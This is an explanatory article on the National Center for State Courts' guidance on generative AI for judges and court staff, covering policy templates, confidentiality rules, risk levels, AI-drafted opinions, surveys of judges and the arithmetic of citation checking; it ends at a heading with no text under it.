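# National Center for State Courts guidance on generative AI for judges and court staff

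## The National Center for State Courts and its guidance on generative AI

The National Center for State Courts (NCSC) is a non-profit organization that researches how state courts in the United States are run and advises the people who run them. Since 2024 it has published guidance, alone and with partners, on how judges and court staff may use generative AI, which is software that produces new text, images or other content in response to a request. The guidance consists of more than a dozen documents by several groups of authors. NCSC has no power over any court, so judges and clerks have to follow its advice only if their court system has adopted it.

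### State courts and NCSC

The United States has a federal court system and a separate court system for each state, as the Federal Judicial Center's *Differences Between Federal and State Courts* (2026) explains. State courts handle most ordinary cases. OpenStax's *The Dual Court System* lists robbery and murder, divorce, wills and estates, contract disputes and personal injury among them, while federal courts hear matters such as bankruptcy, patent infringement and disputes between states. The states also have far more trial courts, roughly 16,000 compared with 94 federal ones, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' teaching sheet *Comparing Federal and State Courts*.

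State court caseloads grew sharply in the 1960s, and so did the need for professional administration. In March 1971, U.S. Chief Justice Warren Burger called for a national clearinghouse to serve all the states. The Conference of Chief Justices, the association of the states' highest judges, led the founding of NCSC later that year, according to the conference's resolution *In Recognition of the 50th Anniversary*. NCSC still works closely with that conference and with the Conference of State Court Administrators (COSCA).

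NCSC had revenue of about $55 million in 2020. The State Justice Institute, a grant-making body that Congress created in 1984, funds part of its AI work, according to Virginia Courts' *National Judicial Administration Organizations*. Courts use NCSC as a consultant as well as a publisher. For example, it worked with Alaska's court system on a chatbot to guide residents through probate forms. The project was meant to last three months but took well over a year, which an NCSC expert attributed to the checking it required, according to the State Justice Institute's *NCSC's National Leadership on AI in the Courts Draws Major Media Attention*.

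Arizona requires its courts to follow NCSC's advice that people review AI output. The state's constitution gives its Supreme Court administrative supervision over all state courts. The court set up an AI steering committee in early 2024, and one of its pages lists three of NCSC's early papers as resources (Arizona Supreme Court, 2024). In October 2024 the state adopted section 1-509 of its Code of Judicial Administration, which governs generative AI in all state courts and requires human review of everything the software produces. NCSC had recommended human review two months earlier, but it became mandatory in Arizona because the state's own judiciary wrote it into its code. Other states have set their own pace and procedures. New Jersey's chief justice created two AI groups in 2023, one for public questions such as the practice of law and one for the judiciary's internal use.

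Judges in states that have adopted no guidance on generative AI still have some of the duties NCSC describes. NCSC's guidance relies heavily on the American Bar Association's Model Code of Judicial Conduct, a template for the state ethics codes that bind judges. NCSC also interprets the duties in the Model Code. For instance, it says the duty of competence "could include" keeping up with relevant technology, though a state's ethics authorities may disagree.

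### Basic terms

Most of the AI tools relevant to courts use a large language model, a program that has processed enormous amounts of text and produces new text by predicting what is likely to come next. The National Center for State Courts' *Artificial Intelligence Guidance for Use of AI and Generative AI in Courts* (2024) gives ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot as examples. A prompt is whatever the user types or uploads to direct the output, such as a question, an instruction or a document to summarize.

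A hallucination is false or invented AI output presented as fact. The best-known kind in law is a citation to a case that does not exist, for which a New York court sanctioned a lawyer in June 2023. NCSC's definition also includes misleading or inaccurate results, so a real case with a misstated holding would count. The risk comes from the software's design, and the 2024 guidance warns that generative AI is not a traditional search engine and that most such platforms are not designed to supply legal authority.

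"AI" on its own is a much looser term. The 2024 guidance applies it to spell check and predictive typing as well as facial recognition, so a court rule about "AI" that doesn't define the term could cover almost every computer in the building. A year later, NCSC acknowledged that the term has no single agreed definition and gave two definitions. It also added an entry missing from the 2024 list, "agentic AI", meaning systems that pursue a goal through several steps with limited supervision.

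### The Rapid Response Team

NCSC announced its AI Rapid Response Team in December 2023. Law360 described it as a joint project of NCSC, the Conference of Chief Justices and COSCA. The team consisted of five judges and three administrators from Alaska, the District of Columbia, Georgia, Idaho, Indiana, Maryland, New York and West Virginia, with support from NCSC staff. Anna Blackburne-Rigsby, chief judge of the District of Columbia's highest court, and Justin Forkner, chief administrative officer of the Indiana Supreme Court, chaired it.

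The team's first concern was how lawyers and people representing themselves use AI to write legal pleadings. The State Justice Institute's announcement, *Response Team will Assist Courts with AI Policy and Practice*, assigned the team to collect orders and rules on this use. Forkner expected the work to help produce model rules on disclosing and certifying it. A COSCA policy paper also lists model court rules among the team's tasks, along with policy recommendations and advice on education.

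The National Center for State Courts began its guidance with a series of short interim papers under the common title *AI and the Courts*. The first, *AI and the Courts: Talking Points*, dates from February 2024 and explains what generative AI is, where courts might use it and how it goes wrong. Two papers followed in March. *Getting Started* encourages courts to experiment in ways that limit risk and refers readers to a companion paper on AI policy. *Platform Considerations* covers vendors' terms and what happens to the data that staff enter. By June the series also included *Digital Evidence and Deepfakes in the Age of AI*.

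On August 7, 2024 the team brought this material together in the longer guidance already mentioned, by which time it had published seven interim papers. Much of the March wording reappears there. The advice on getting started grew from six steps to seven. A court should:

1. decide between tools that may reuse what people type into them and tools that keep it inside a controlled system;
2. get permission and understand the terms of use;
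3. pick a few simple, low-risk tasks;
4. have a knowledgeable person review the output;
5. train staff and judges;
6. prepare for more advanced tasks through pilot projects;
7. share what it learns with other courts.

The choice between kinds of tool is the new step.

The August document contains no model rules. For filings by lawyers and litigants, it recommends that each court review its existing rules and consider whether they need clarifying. It devotes more space to the courts' own use of AI. It has the closest tie of any of the documents to the leadership of the state courts, because every member of the team held a senior post in a court system. Their positions give it weight with chief justices elsewhere who are deciding what to adopt, but it is not binding, even in the members' own jurisdictions.

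### The AI Policy Consortium and the documents of 2025

In June 2024, two months before the August guidance appeared, NCSC and the Thomson Reuters Institute announced a second project, the TRI/NCSC AI Policy Consortium for Law and Courts. The institute is an arm of the company that sells the legal research service Westlaw. An article in NCSC's 2024 annual report, *NCSC teams with Thomson Reuters Institute to inform, educate judiciary on AI*, lists 13 members. Blackburne-Rigsby and Justice Beth Walker of West Virginia came from the Rapid Response Team. The others included a federal appeals judge, judges from England and Ontario, law school deans, the chair of a large law firm and the head of the American Arbitration Association. The consortium divided its work among four groups, on governance and ethics, workforce readiness, rules and practices, and access to justice.

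Its documents therefore come from a wider group than the state courts' own leadership, and they are written for a wider group too. The TRI/NCSC AI Policy Consortium's *Principles and Practices for Using AI Responsibly and Effectively in Courts* (February 2025) addresses court administrators, judges and legal professionals. In nine pages, it sets out seven ethical principles, a scale of risk levels for different uses, and advice on putting a tool into service. It ends with a self-assessment of 33 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user has confirmed that the court system approved the tool. Three or more "no" answers in any part mean "significant improvements needed". The scoring is crude, since it gives a missing backup plan the same weight as a missing procedure for reporting incidents, but the self-assessment is one of the few parts of the guidance that an individual judge or clerk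 can work through alone in a few minutes.

The TRI/NCSC AI Policy Consortium published *Key Considerations for the Use of Generative AI Tools in Legal Practice* (2025) in August 2025. The document focuses more on the tools than on their users. It describes how software for legal work should be trained, tested before use and monitored afterwards, with stricter requirements for riskier tasks, and it revises the earlier scale of risks. Most trial courts can't meet some of these requirements, such as having several legal professionals who know the subject and the jurisdiction vet the answer keys to test questions for higher-risk tools. The consortium suggests sharing that work with universities, bar associations and technology providers.

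The National Center for State Courts' *AI Readiness for the State Courts* (2025), the longest of the documents, followed a month later. It is a manual for court leaders, whether they run a state's courts or a single courthouse. It covers three levels: laying foundations, carrying out a first AI project, and learning from the result. Andrea Miller of NCSC directed the project, and the workgroup included court technologists, academics and three former members of the Rapid Response Team. The State Justice Institute funded the manual's development with a grant.

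According to a note in the manual's opening pages, the views in it are the authors' own and not necessarily the official position of the institute or NCSC. Such disclaimers are common in grant-funded work, and nothing suggests that NCSC disagrees with the manual, which it publishes and promotes. The disclaimer matters more than usual here because the manual has eleven pages on writing an internal AI policy, while the August 2024 guidance has about one. A court that wants detailed help with a policy will therefore rely on the text that NCSC has least committed itself to. The court can cite the manual as expert advice, but not as NCSC's official view.

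The consortium added training last, introducing a free course called *AI Literacy for Courts* in November 2025. The course has separate paths for judges, administrators, staff attorneys, court reporters, clerks and interpreters. It includes more than 20 resources, eight of them for everyone, according to the State Justice Institute's *AI Literacy Curriculum Assists Judges, Court Personnel in Implementing AI Responsibly*. The course appears to be voluntary almost everywhere. In June 2026, an NCSC consultant told Law360 that the organization was not aware of any state court system that specifically required AI training for judicial officers (*As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags*, 2026).

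| Date | Document | Written by | Intended readers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From February 2024 | *AI and the Courts* (interim papers) | Rapid Response Team | Court leaders | First orientation, one topic at a time |
| August 2024 | *Guidance for Use of AI and Generative AI in Courts* | Rapid Response Team | State court leaders and judges | General guidance for courts starting to use AI |
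| February 2025 | *Principles and Practices* | AI Policy Consortium | Administrators, judges, legal professionals | Ethical principles, risk levels, self-assessment |
| August 2025 | *Key Considerations* | AI Policy Consortium | Court and legal professionals choosing tools | Standards for assessing legal AI tools |
| September 2025 | *AI Readiness for the State Courts* | Workgroup under an NCSC director | Court leaders and others who decide on AI | Step-by-step planning, including a policy |
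| November 2025 | *AI Literacy for Courts* | AI Policy Consortium | Judges and staff, by role | Training |

### More recent publications

The consortium has since begun studying how courts use AI. For the National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI*, its governance group drew on hour-long interviews with 13 state and federal judges in ten states, held in October and November 2025. All 13 were using generative AI, and all agreed that judges must remain "the deciders". Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* led with the finding that all 13 used it. The consortium had picked the judges as early adopters, so the interviews are informative about how enthusiasts work but don't measure how many judges use the software. The Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 Survey of State Courts Report* (2026) is a broader source, for which the institute and NCSC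 surveyed court professionals and held focus groups. Respondents saw AI as a way to relieve heavy workloads, but worried about the loss of skills and about malicious use.

By December 2026 the National Center for State Courts' page *TRI/NCSC AI Policy Consortium for Law & Courts* also featured questions and answers on privacy, bias and budgets, and a guide for lawyers on AI hallucinations. In September 2026 the consortium updated its webinar and bench cards (short reference sheets for judges) on AI-generated evidence. These materials concern what parties submit to a court.

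NCSC has closed its "sandbox", where judges and staff could try out AI tools safely. *NCSC's ongoing commitment to helping courts navigate AI* explains that it did so because courts are now more comfortable with the technology. A court that still wants its staff to practice before they use AI on real cases has to arrange that itself.

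## Writing a court's AI policy and protecting confidential information

The National Center for State Courts (NCSC) advises courts to let their staff use AI under written rules. *Preparing Your Court for AI* (2024), an eight-step list from the Rapid Response Team, advises courts against banning AI altogether and against allowing unchecked use of free public tools. Most of the later advice on policies covers how to allow AI use within limits.

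### From committee to first project

The National Center for State Courts' (NCSC) September 2025 readiness manual has the fullest account of the process. The process begins with a governance committee, which decides whether the court should use a given tool and whether it can. Members should include people with authority, such as a presiding judge or court administrator, along with technical staff and clerks who do the daily work. NCSC also suggests outsiders such as ethicists and community representatives. A court can give the job to an existing committee, as the Superior Court in Orange County, California, did when it put AI under the council that oversees its data.

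The committee first writes a statement of principles, usually one or two pages long. NCSC groups its suggestions under transparency, accountability, fairness and human-centered design. Its suggestions on human-centered design, the most concrete of the four, are that people should have the final say on anything an automated system decides, and that a court shouldn't automate the convenient parts of a job and leave an employee with whatever remains.

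The next step is an interim policy on internal use. NCSC advises courts to address the most immediate risks in it rather than try to cover every issue. The policy should also tell staff what they may and may not do for now and set a date or milestone for review.

Training staff and checking data take time, so NCSC wants courts to begin both well before any AI project. For each role, the court works out what an employee needs to know about AI at hiring, after a year and before promotion, and checks this in performance reviews. It also looks for missing or wrong entries in its case management system, because a tool built on bad data may repeat and magnify the errors.

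The committee chooses a first project by scoring candidate tasks from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, including risk, time saved and staff support. A good candidate is internal and repetitive, and the court can finish and evaluate it within 6 to 12 months. The court then uses what it learned to revise its plans.

NCSC's online governance tool sets out a year of monthly meetings to prepare for a court's first AI project. That is a long time to wait for rules when any clerk can already open a public chatbot. The manual allows courts to start with the part they need most, which for most will be a rule on confidential information.

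### What NCSC offers as a template

The National Center for State Courts (NCSC) appears never to have published a model policy with blanks for a court to fill in. Neither the manual nor *AI in state courts*, the NCSC web page with a map of court orders and policies, contains one. The State Justice Institute describes the AI Policy Consortium as developing "model approaches" for AI governance, which could suggest otherwise. The manual does link to a template from an outside body, the Responsible AI Institute.

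The National Center for State Courts (NCSC) also offers a list of topics for a court's AI policy to cover, which it issued as an interim paper in April 2024. The Rapid Response Team repeated the list almost word for word that August in *Guidance for Use of AI and Generative AI in Courts* (2024). The list includes scope, acceptable and prohibited uses, data protection law, bias, security updates, and what to do when someone breaks the policy. It doesn't suggest wording, but it refers readers to Kentucky's and Utah's policies.

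The other aid, in the readiness manual, is a collection of clauses from the policies of eight state court systems. NCSC sorts them under nine headings and says that not every court will need all nine.

| Provision | What it settles | Example from a state policy |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Why the court has a policy | Delaware: safe and appropriate use |
| Scope | Which people, tools, tasks and devices it covers | South Carolina: includes interns and volunteers |
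| Definitions | What terms such as "non-public" mean | Delaware: defines "approved" generative AI |
| Human oversight | Who answers for the output | Utah: the person who uses it |
| Allowed and prohibited uses | What staff may do | Utah: six purposes, including legal research and drafts |
| Response to a breach | Whom to tell, and when | South Dakota: the help desk and a supervisor, immediately |
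| Approval authority | Who may approve a tool or a use | Connecticut: the employee's supervisor |
| Training | What staff must learn | Utah: a court-approved course before first use |
| Updates | When the policy changes | South Carolina: on a further order of the chief justice or Supreme Court |

The nine headings leave out several items from the 2024 list, including data protection law, security updates for AI tools, and monitoring whether staff follow the policy. A court that builds its policy from the clauses alone could have no way to find out whether anyone breaks it. NCSC also warns that some of the material dates quickly. In January 2025, the Arizona Supreme Court's *Amending Arizona Code of Judicial Administration § 1-509* (2025) added a category of tools approved for testing only. Staff may not use live court data in these tools unless they have redacted or anonymized it. NCSC's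 September 2025 description of Arizona's categories doesn't mention this addition.

### Approval or guidelines

NCSC divides state policies into two types. In Arizona, Connecticut, Delaware, Maryland, South Carolina and Utah, staff may use AI only in ways the court has approved. Kentucky's Office of Information and Technology Services and South Dakota let staff use AI without asking first, as long as they follow guidelines.

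NCSC's heading for the first format, "Requirement of Court Approval for Each AI Use", accurately describes only Connecticut's policy, which requires employees to get a supervisor's permission every time they use AI. Arizona, Delaware, Maryland and South Carolina approve tools, which staff can then use repeatedly. Utah approves the purposes for which staff can use AI. The Maryland Judiciary (2024) also told employees to get a supervisor's approval before using generative AI.

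Approving tools in advance lets lawyers and technical staff read the vendor's terms before anyone enters court data. A clerk can't tell from a chat window what the vendor does with the text. But the court then has to keep its list of approved tools current. The New York State Unified Court System's *Interim Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asks users to check its list of approved products regularly, because new tools appear daily and existing products keep gaining AI features. Approving each use takes even more work, and a supervisor who has to approve every draft email will probably stop reading them closely.

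Guidelines suit a small court system because they cost less than running an office to vet tools. They also apply to tools that don't exist yet. The South Dakota Unified Judicial System's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Guidance*, from June 2024, is a few pages long, including sample prompts. But guidelines rely on each employee to recognize sensitive information. If the court hasn't checked any tools, its guidelines also have to be strict enough for the least secure one, so staff get no benefit from safer products.

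NCSC doesn't recommend either format. Its eight steps from 2024 favor approving tools, since they call for a legal review of the terms and a security review of the software. It is sensible for most courts to approve tools centrally and leave routine tasks to guidelines. New York does roughly this, with its technology division approving products as technically safe and any judge or supervisor still able to forbid a product for a particular task.

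### State policies since 2025

California has a fill-in AI policy for courts, which NCSC lacks. The state's AI task force published the five-page model in February 2025, with brackets for each court to complete and boxes around the optional clauses. The Judicial Council of California's *Rule and Standard for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court-Related Work* (2025), which proposes a statewide rule, includes the model's text. The task force's chair, Hill (2025), told the council that July that the model would be updated, so a court borrowing from it should check for a later version.

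The Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) required every court that did not prohibit generative AI to adopt a use policy by December 15, 2025. A court can comply by copying the non-optional sections of the model policy. The rule covers everything court staff do, but it covers judges only when they are not deciding cases. A separate standard for deciding cases tells judges what they "should" do and leaves them more discretion. California courts may still ban generative AI completely, although NCSC advises against it.

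New York's interim policy took effect in October 2025 and applies to all judges and employees of the state court system. Staff may use only approved products, and only after an initial training course. The New York State Unified Court System (2026) reports that more than 200 judges and employees had completed a pilot of Microsoft's Copilot Chat by January 2026.

Indiana's trial courts are organized by county, with very different budgets and technical support, so the state's AI Governance Committee wrote materials that each court can adopt, change or reject. *From Guardrails to Toolkit* (O'Malley, 2026) describes a starter card, a checklist, model policy terms and a buyer's guide. They were released in the fall of 2025, according to Morris in the Indiana Capital Chronicle. O'Malley, the committee's chair, cautions judges against banning AI completely, because common programs such as Microsoft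 Office already contain it. Judges who manage probation departments also face vendors trying to sell AI products to those departments. The starter card refers judges to NCSC's sandbox for practice, but the sandbox has since closed.

North Dakota adopted a much shorter policy in May 2026. The North Dakota Court System's *Order 36* (2026) allows only licensed or approved products and lists 14 sample uses, including first drafts of legal documents.

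### What staff must not enter, and what to ask vendors

In its 2024 guidance, the National Center for State Courts tells court personnel not to enter confidential, sensitive or privileged information, including draft decisions and opinions, into a tool that may reuse it. A draft could reveal the outcome of a case before the parties know it, but drafts are easy to overlook because they contain the judge's own words.

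State policies go into more detail. The Arizona Code of Judicial Administration's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technology and Large Language Models* (2024) protects draft orders, internal manuals, law clerks' notes, juror records, mental health case records and anything under seal. California's rule adds the addresses and phone numbers of parties, victims and witnesses. The New York State Unified Court System's policy is stricter and bars users from uploading any document filed in a court, even a public one, to a tool the court system does not control. A judge may later seal the case, or the document may be poorly redacted, and an upload would make the exposure permanent. California's model policy includes the same ban as an optional clause.

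Whether a tool is safe for confidential material depends largely on the vendor's terms. In its March 2024 paper on platforms, the National Center for State Courts advised courts to find out:

- whether other users, the provider or third parties can see the prompts or the output;
- how the provider stores them;
- whether the provider will use them to train or fine-tune its model.

The same questions apply to click-through agreements, and a court should decide in advance who has authority to accept one. Arizona's judicial leaders must also consider where the vendor processes the content and how securely it is transmitted. The Arizona Judicial Branch's product review form has fields for the source of the model's training data and a color code for the court data involved, with red for confidential. NCSC suggests turning off chat history where possible. This is a weaker safeguard than a contract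 term because it depends on each user remembering.

Vendors may also add AI to software that a court already uses. NCSC notes that companies such as Zoom and Adobe may change their terms when they do this, and recommends rereading the terms continually, which few courts have the staff to do. According to the Indiana Court Times (2025), the Indiana Supreme Court instead requires its employees to find out whether a vendor's software includes AI whenever they sign a new license or upgrade a service to add an AI element. The vendor must give assurances that court data won't enter a generative model that shares input with other installations of the software.

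Tools connected directly to court records need a different kind of rule. In *Key Considerations*, the TRI/NCSC AI Policy Consortium warns about the Model Context Protocol, a standard for two-way connections between AI tools and data sources. A connected tool can retrieve a file that nobody typed or uploaded, so a ban on "entering" confidential information may not cover it. The consortium calls for strict security protocols but doesn't explain how to limit what such a tool can access. A court's policy should also specify which records the tool may open and for which users. Microsoft 365 Copilot presents a similar problem, whether or not it uses that protocol, because it draws on a user's emails, meetings and documents. New York's October 2025 list included Copilot but marked it as currently unavailable.

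### Why the "open" and "closed" labels mislead

The 2024 guidance bases its confidentiality rule on a distinction between open and closed AI models. It defines an open model as publicly accessible, with source code that anyone can modify, and warns that anyone may be able to obtain the data users enter. It later cites ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot as tools that use open training models.

The 2024 definition combines two unrelated properties, whether a model's files are public and whether a service is open to the public. Anyone can download a published model, and a court could run it on its own computers without sending data to anyone. The familiar version of ChatGPT is open to the public, but its company doesn't release the model it runs on. Read literally, the definition would forbid putting confidential data into a published model on the court's own computers, even though that may be more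 private than using ChatGPT.

The labels also don't distinguish retention from public exposure. A vendor may store a prompt without training on it, or train on it without the text reaching another user, so storage, training and disclosure are separate risks, each with its own contract term. A court told only that a tool is "closed" doesn't know how long the vendor keeps its data or which of the vendor's employees can read it. Elsewhere, the guidance describes closed models as those built from specified datasets, which has no bearing on what happens to a prompt.

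A product's name alone is not enough to classify a tool as open or private. The National Center for State Courts listed Copilot among the open tools, while New York classifies Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat as private when staff use it inside the court system's own Microsoft environment.

Arizona avoids most of this confusion. It calls a system "sequestered" if the vendor protects the confidentiality of what users enter, and "non-sequestered" if the vendor does not. The test depends on the vendor's conduct, not on who published the model. It is still incomplete, because "protects" could mean several things, but Arizona also has judicial leaders decide what content may go into even a sequestered system, after considering what data the vendor collects and keeps and how it uses that data.

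Other states use similar tests with different wording. California's draft rule counted any publicly available system as public. Under the final version, a system is public if people outside the court can access the court's data or use it to train AI, so a commercial product with the right contract can qualify as non-public. North Dakota keeps the older term "closed-box" but defines it better, as a product that, by contract or configuration, doesn't retain or reuse input and output for training or for third parties. Indiana's model terms have three classes: open, closed, and closed-and-sequestered. LLRX's *Courts Adapt to the Challenges of Generative AI* reports that Pennsylvania distinguishes "secured" from "non-secured" systems.

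NCSC seems to have moved away from its labels "open" and "closed". The glossary in the 2025 manual doesn't include them, and the manual lists "sequestered system" among the terms that court policies commonly define. But the 2024 guidance is still in circulation, and a court that uses it should replace those labels with the three questions about access, storage and training.

### A sealed report in a guardianship file

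Suppose a clerk wants an AI summary of a guardianship file before a hearing. Most of the file is public, but it contains a sealed medical report.

In Connecticut, the clerk needs a supervisor's approval for this use. Even with approval, the clerk has to remove the sealed report and any other non-public material before asking for a summary of the rest. The clauses in NCSC's manual forbid employees to put non-public information into a large language model, and they make no exception for secure tools.

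In Arizona, what the clerk can enter depends on the tool. If the state has approved it for public content only, the clerk must leave out the sealed report. Under the Arizona Code of Judicial Administration, the clerk must also leave out public pages that could enable someone to discover the sealed content, such as a motion discussing the diagnosis. If the tool is sequestered and approved for all purposes, and judicial leaders have cleared it for sealed records, the clerk can enter the whole file. When the summary is for a judge, the clerk needs that judge's approval before using any AI material in it.

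In South Dakota, the clerk needs no approval but can enter very little information. The South Dakota Unified Judicial System tells employees not to enter names, addresses, dates of birth or anything unsuitable for public viewing into AI systems. Names, addresses and dates of birth appear throughout a guardianship file, so removing them could take longer than reading the file. The state's sample prompts are less strict, and one is for summarizing notes from the previous week's court proceedings, which would normally include names.

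Of these three states, only Arizona allows AI summaries of the complete file, and only after officials have assessed the tool. The simple rules in Connecticut and South Dakota are safer in a court where nobody has assessed the tool, but they prevent a court with a secure tool from using it for some of its most useful work.

### What the consortium asks of legal AI tools

*Key Considerations* also sets standards for the AI tools, because a tool that keeps information confidential may still do legal work poorly. The TRI/NCSC AI Policy Consortium says that software designed for legal work must be trained on comprehensive, curated legal datasets. For high-risk work such as drafting opinions, the datasets should cover the main areas of law, the jurisdiction's statutes and local practices, professional conduct rules, and practical skills such as legal writing.

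The consortium wants AI tools tested on a standard set of legal tasks before a court deploys them, and regularly afterwards, because performance can decline as the law or the data changes. The test questions should also change so that vendors can't prepare their products for them. The consortium wants limits on how often a tool hallucinates but doesn't propose a number, so each court or its vendor would have to set one.

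The Thomson Reuters Institute, one of the consortium's two founders, has an interest in these standards because its parent company sells Westlaw, which includes AI research features. A requirement for curated legal data favors companies that already own large legal databases over makers of general chatbots. *Key Considerations* doesn't discuss this conflict.

Several facts suggest that the standards are not a sales pitch. The testing requirements apply to Westlaw as much as to its competitors, and the consortium says that hallucinations remain a risk even with legal training. It makes users responsible for accuracy and tells legal professionals who don't understand how a tool works to rely on an independent source's evaluation. In its 2024 guidance, NCSC had also cited a Stanford study that found inaccuracies in the AI research tools of both Westlaw and Lexis. New York's court system, which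 sells no such product, likewise considers general-purpose AI unsuitable for legal research and writing.

The conflict still affects how much weight to give each standard. A vendor's description of its training data is hard for a court to check and may be a poor guide to how well the tool works. Results on questions from the court's own jurisdiction are better evidence, and a court can compare them across products from any vendor.

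## Choosing tasks, checking output and disclosing AI use

In its 2024 guidance, the National Center for State Courts suggests that courts start with tasks that involve no confidential information and that a person can easily check, such as internal emails, training plans, meeting agendas and summaries of published supreme court opinions. The list also includes performance evaluations, which are a questionable choice for beginners because they affect people's jobs, and the center warns in the same document about biased AI tools in hiring.

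### Four levels of risk

In 2025 the AI Policy Consortium set out a scale with four levels of risk. The riskier the task, the more closely a person has to supervise the software. A "human-on-the-loop" supervises the process in general, while a "human-in-the-loop" reviews and corrects each output before anyone uses it. The table gives the August 2025 version.

| Risk | Examples | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
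| Minimal | Spellcheck, meeting summaries, first drafts of emails, retrieving data from routine filings, courthouse wayfinding kiosks | Human-on-the-loop |
| Moderate | Research on a reliable platform, transcribing a recording, help with routine procedural filings | Human-in-the-loop, who verifies the content |
| High | Drafting a substantive brief or opinion, predicting reoffending for pretrial release or sentencing | Human-in-the-loop, who also makes every legal decision |
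| Unacceptable | Automated decisions about incarceration, family relations, health or housing; judging whether a witness is credible | None is enough: AI should not decide |

EVA, a chatbot for court staff in Orange County, California, is an example of lighter oversight. It answers employees' questions from a curated set of court procedures and cites its sources, and nobody approves each answer in advance. According to the National Center for State Courts, employees rate the answers, and subject experts monitor the ratings and correct the underlying procedures. This works because the users are court employees who can look up the cited procedure.

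Courts should ask what a vendor means by "human-in-the-loop". Thomson Reuters' *Responsible AI use for courts* (2026) defines it as people building their knowledge and feedback into the system's learning process. Under the consortium's definition, a judge has to review the draft, whether or not the software learns from the corrections.

### Drafting opinions

In February 2025 the TRI/NCSC AI Policy Consortium rated drafting an opinion as moderate risk, the same as legal research on a reliable platform. Its August document rated drafting a substantive opinion as high risk, because opinions directly affect precedent and individual rights, but didn't mention the earlier rating. The change was sensible, since the February document already defined high-risk uses as those that may affect a person's rights. But NCSC's September 2025 manual refers readers to both documents without pointing out the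 conflict, so a court could easily adopt the older rating.

Both risk levels require a human in the loop, so the new rating changes the review of drafts less than it seems to. It could have more effect on openness. Under the February document, courts should communicate openly about high-risk tools and seek community input on high-risk uses, especially from the people most affected. The consortium doesn't say whether those duties follow the August ratings. If they do, a court should consult the public before its judges draft opinions with AI.

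Courts also have to decide which rulings are "substantive". The August document puts routine orders between moderate and high risk. A default judgment that evicts a tenant may be a one-page form, so courts should rate documents by their effect on the parties rather than their length.

The August document is less clear about whether judges may use AI drafts at all. It permits them for substantive opinions under close review, but it also says that using AI for even an initial draft is unacceptable if the draft could improperly influence the final decision, "even if subconsciously". Almost any draft could do that, since a judge who reads a fluent draft denying a motion before deciding may find denial the natural result. Close review can't reveal an influence that the judge doesn't notice. Taken literally, this clause forbids most of what the high-risk category allows. The word "improperly" could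 narrow the ban, but the consortium doesn't define it.

The most practical way to read the guidance is that judges should decide a case before asking AI for a draft. Some judges already do this, according to the consortium's interviews. Deciding first protects the outcome better than the reasoning, because a judge may still accept an argument from the draft that they would not have made. Judges who don't write the draft themselves also lose a chance to notice, while writing, that their conclusion is weak. They can reduce both risks by writing down the result and main reasons before requesting the draft, then comparing the draft with their notes.

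State policies treat AI drafts differently. South Carolina forbids staff to use AI text verbatim and requires direct human oversight of any AI-drafted order or opinion. South Dakota says generative AI should not make decisions or provide recommendations. A ban on verbatim use is easy to understand, but it doesn't stop a draft from influencing a judge, who can reword every sentence and keep the conclusion.

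### How 13 early adopters use AI

In late 2025, the consortium interviewed 13 judges, who ranged from trial judges to chief justices and included bankruptcy and probate judges. The anonymous interviews covered each judge's past, current and possible future use of generative AI. The consortium began the project because it had little data on what judges were doing, according to co-author Amy Cyphert in West Virginia University's *WVU legal expert finds judges cautiously adopting AI while guarding human authority* (2026).

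The judges mostly used AI for lower-risk work such as planning training events, preparing speeches and transcribing meeting notes. Some also summarized long filings, prepared questions for oral argument or drafted opinions after deciding the case. Law360 reports that several compared the software to a judicial intern and gave it only questions they already knew the general answer to. Limiting its use this way makes errors easier to spot but makes the software less helpful with unfamiliar law.

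Every judge raised concerns about hallucinations, and many had seen an AI tool cite a fictitious case or misdescribe a real one. Several had stopped using generative AI for legal research because checking the results took as much time as the software saved. The judges also worried about privacy, the loss of writing skills among young lawyers, and a large increase in filings from people representing themselves. They wanted training in writing prompts and spotting errors.

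The consortium chose early adopters, so the interviews can't show how common AI use is among judges. They are more useful as a source of working methods, such as deciding before drafting, but are weaker evidence that those methods succeed because they recorded what judges said about their work without testing it.

In late 2025 researchers surveyed 502 randomly selected federal judges about their use of AI, and 112 replied, according to LawSites' *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026). About 62% of those who replied used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 5.4% used one daily. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. If none of the judges who didn't reply used AI, the share among all 502 would be about 14%.

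State courts may differ. In a 2025 Thomson Reuters Institute survey, 17% of state, county and municipal court professionals said their court was using generative AI (Thomson Reuters, 2025). The question was about courts, so the result doesn't measure how many state judges use AI on their own.

### Checking the output

Under the 2024 guidance, courts should presume that AI output contains errors and probably bias. Someone who knows the subject should review it for accuracy, bias and completeness before anyone relies on it. The consortium also advises users to verify legal citations and factual claims, and to question any conclusions in the output.

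Whoever checks a citation has to confirm that the case exists, supports the point and is still good law. The National Center for State Courts' *A legal practitioner's guide to AI & hallucinations* lists distorted holdings, altered quotations and standards blended from different jurisdictions, along with invented cases. A citation checker can quickly catch an invented case, but someone has to read a real one to find out whether it supports the point.

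Under the 2024 guidance, a court may consider checking documents periodically instead of reviewing every one once staff are comfortable with a tool's reliability. This is reasonable for meeting minutes but risky for legal research.

If a tool gets 5% of its citations wrong and the errors are independent, a memo with 20 citations has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of containing no errors and a 64% chance of containing at least one. If a memo has exactly one false citation and a clerk checks five of the 20 at random, the clerk will miss it 75% of the time. Across all such memos from the tool, about 42% would pass this check and still contain a false citation.

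Even if only 1% of citations were wrong, about 18% of memos with 20 citations would contain an error. Real errors may cluster, since a question about an obscure point of law could produce several invented cases at once. Fewer memos would then be faulty, and random checks would catch a larger share of them. But NCSC's spot-checking is looser than the kind in this example, because staff would not open some documents at all.

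Spot checks are better suited to measuring a tool's reliability. Under the same assumption of independence, a court would need about 60 randomly chosen citations without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 5%, and about 300 to be equally confident that it was below 1%. It would have to repeat the test after a major software change. The results could help a court choose between products, but someone would still need to check every citation in a ruling.

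NCSC's later advice is stricter on this point. The consortium's February 2025 self-assessment asks whether users verify all legal citations, and the hallucination guide tells readers to check every citation, statute, rule and claim. The guide also advises matching the effort spent on checking to the risk. A court can do both by checking all legal authority and limiting spot checks to low-risk administrative work.

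### What is known about error rates

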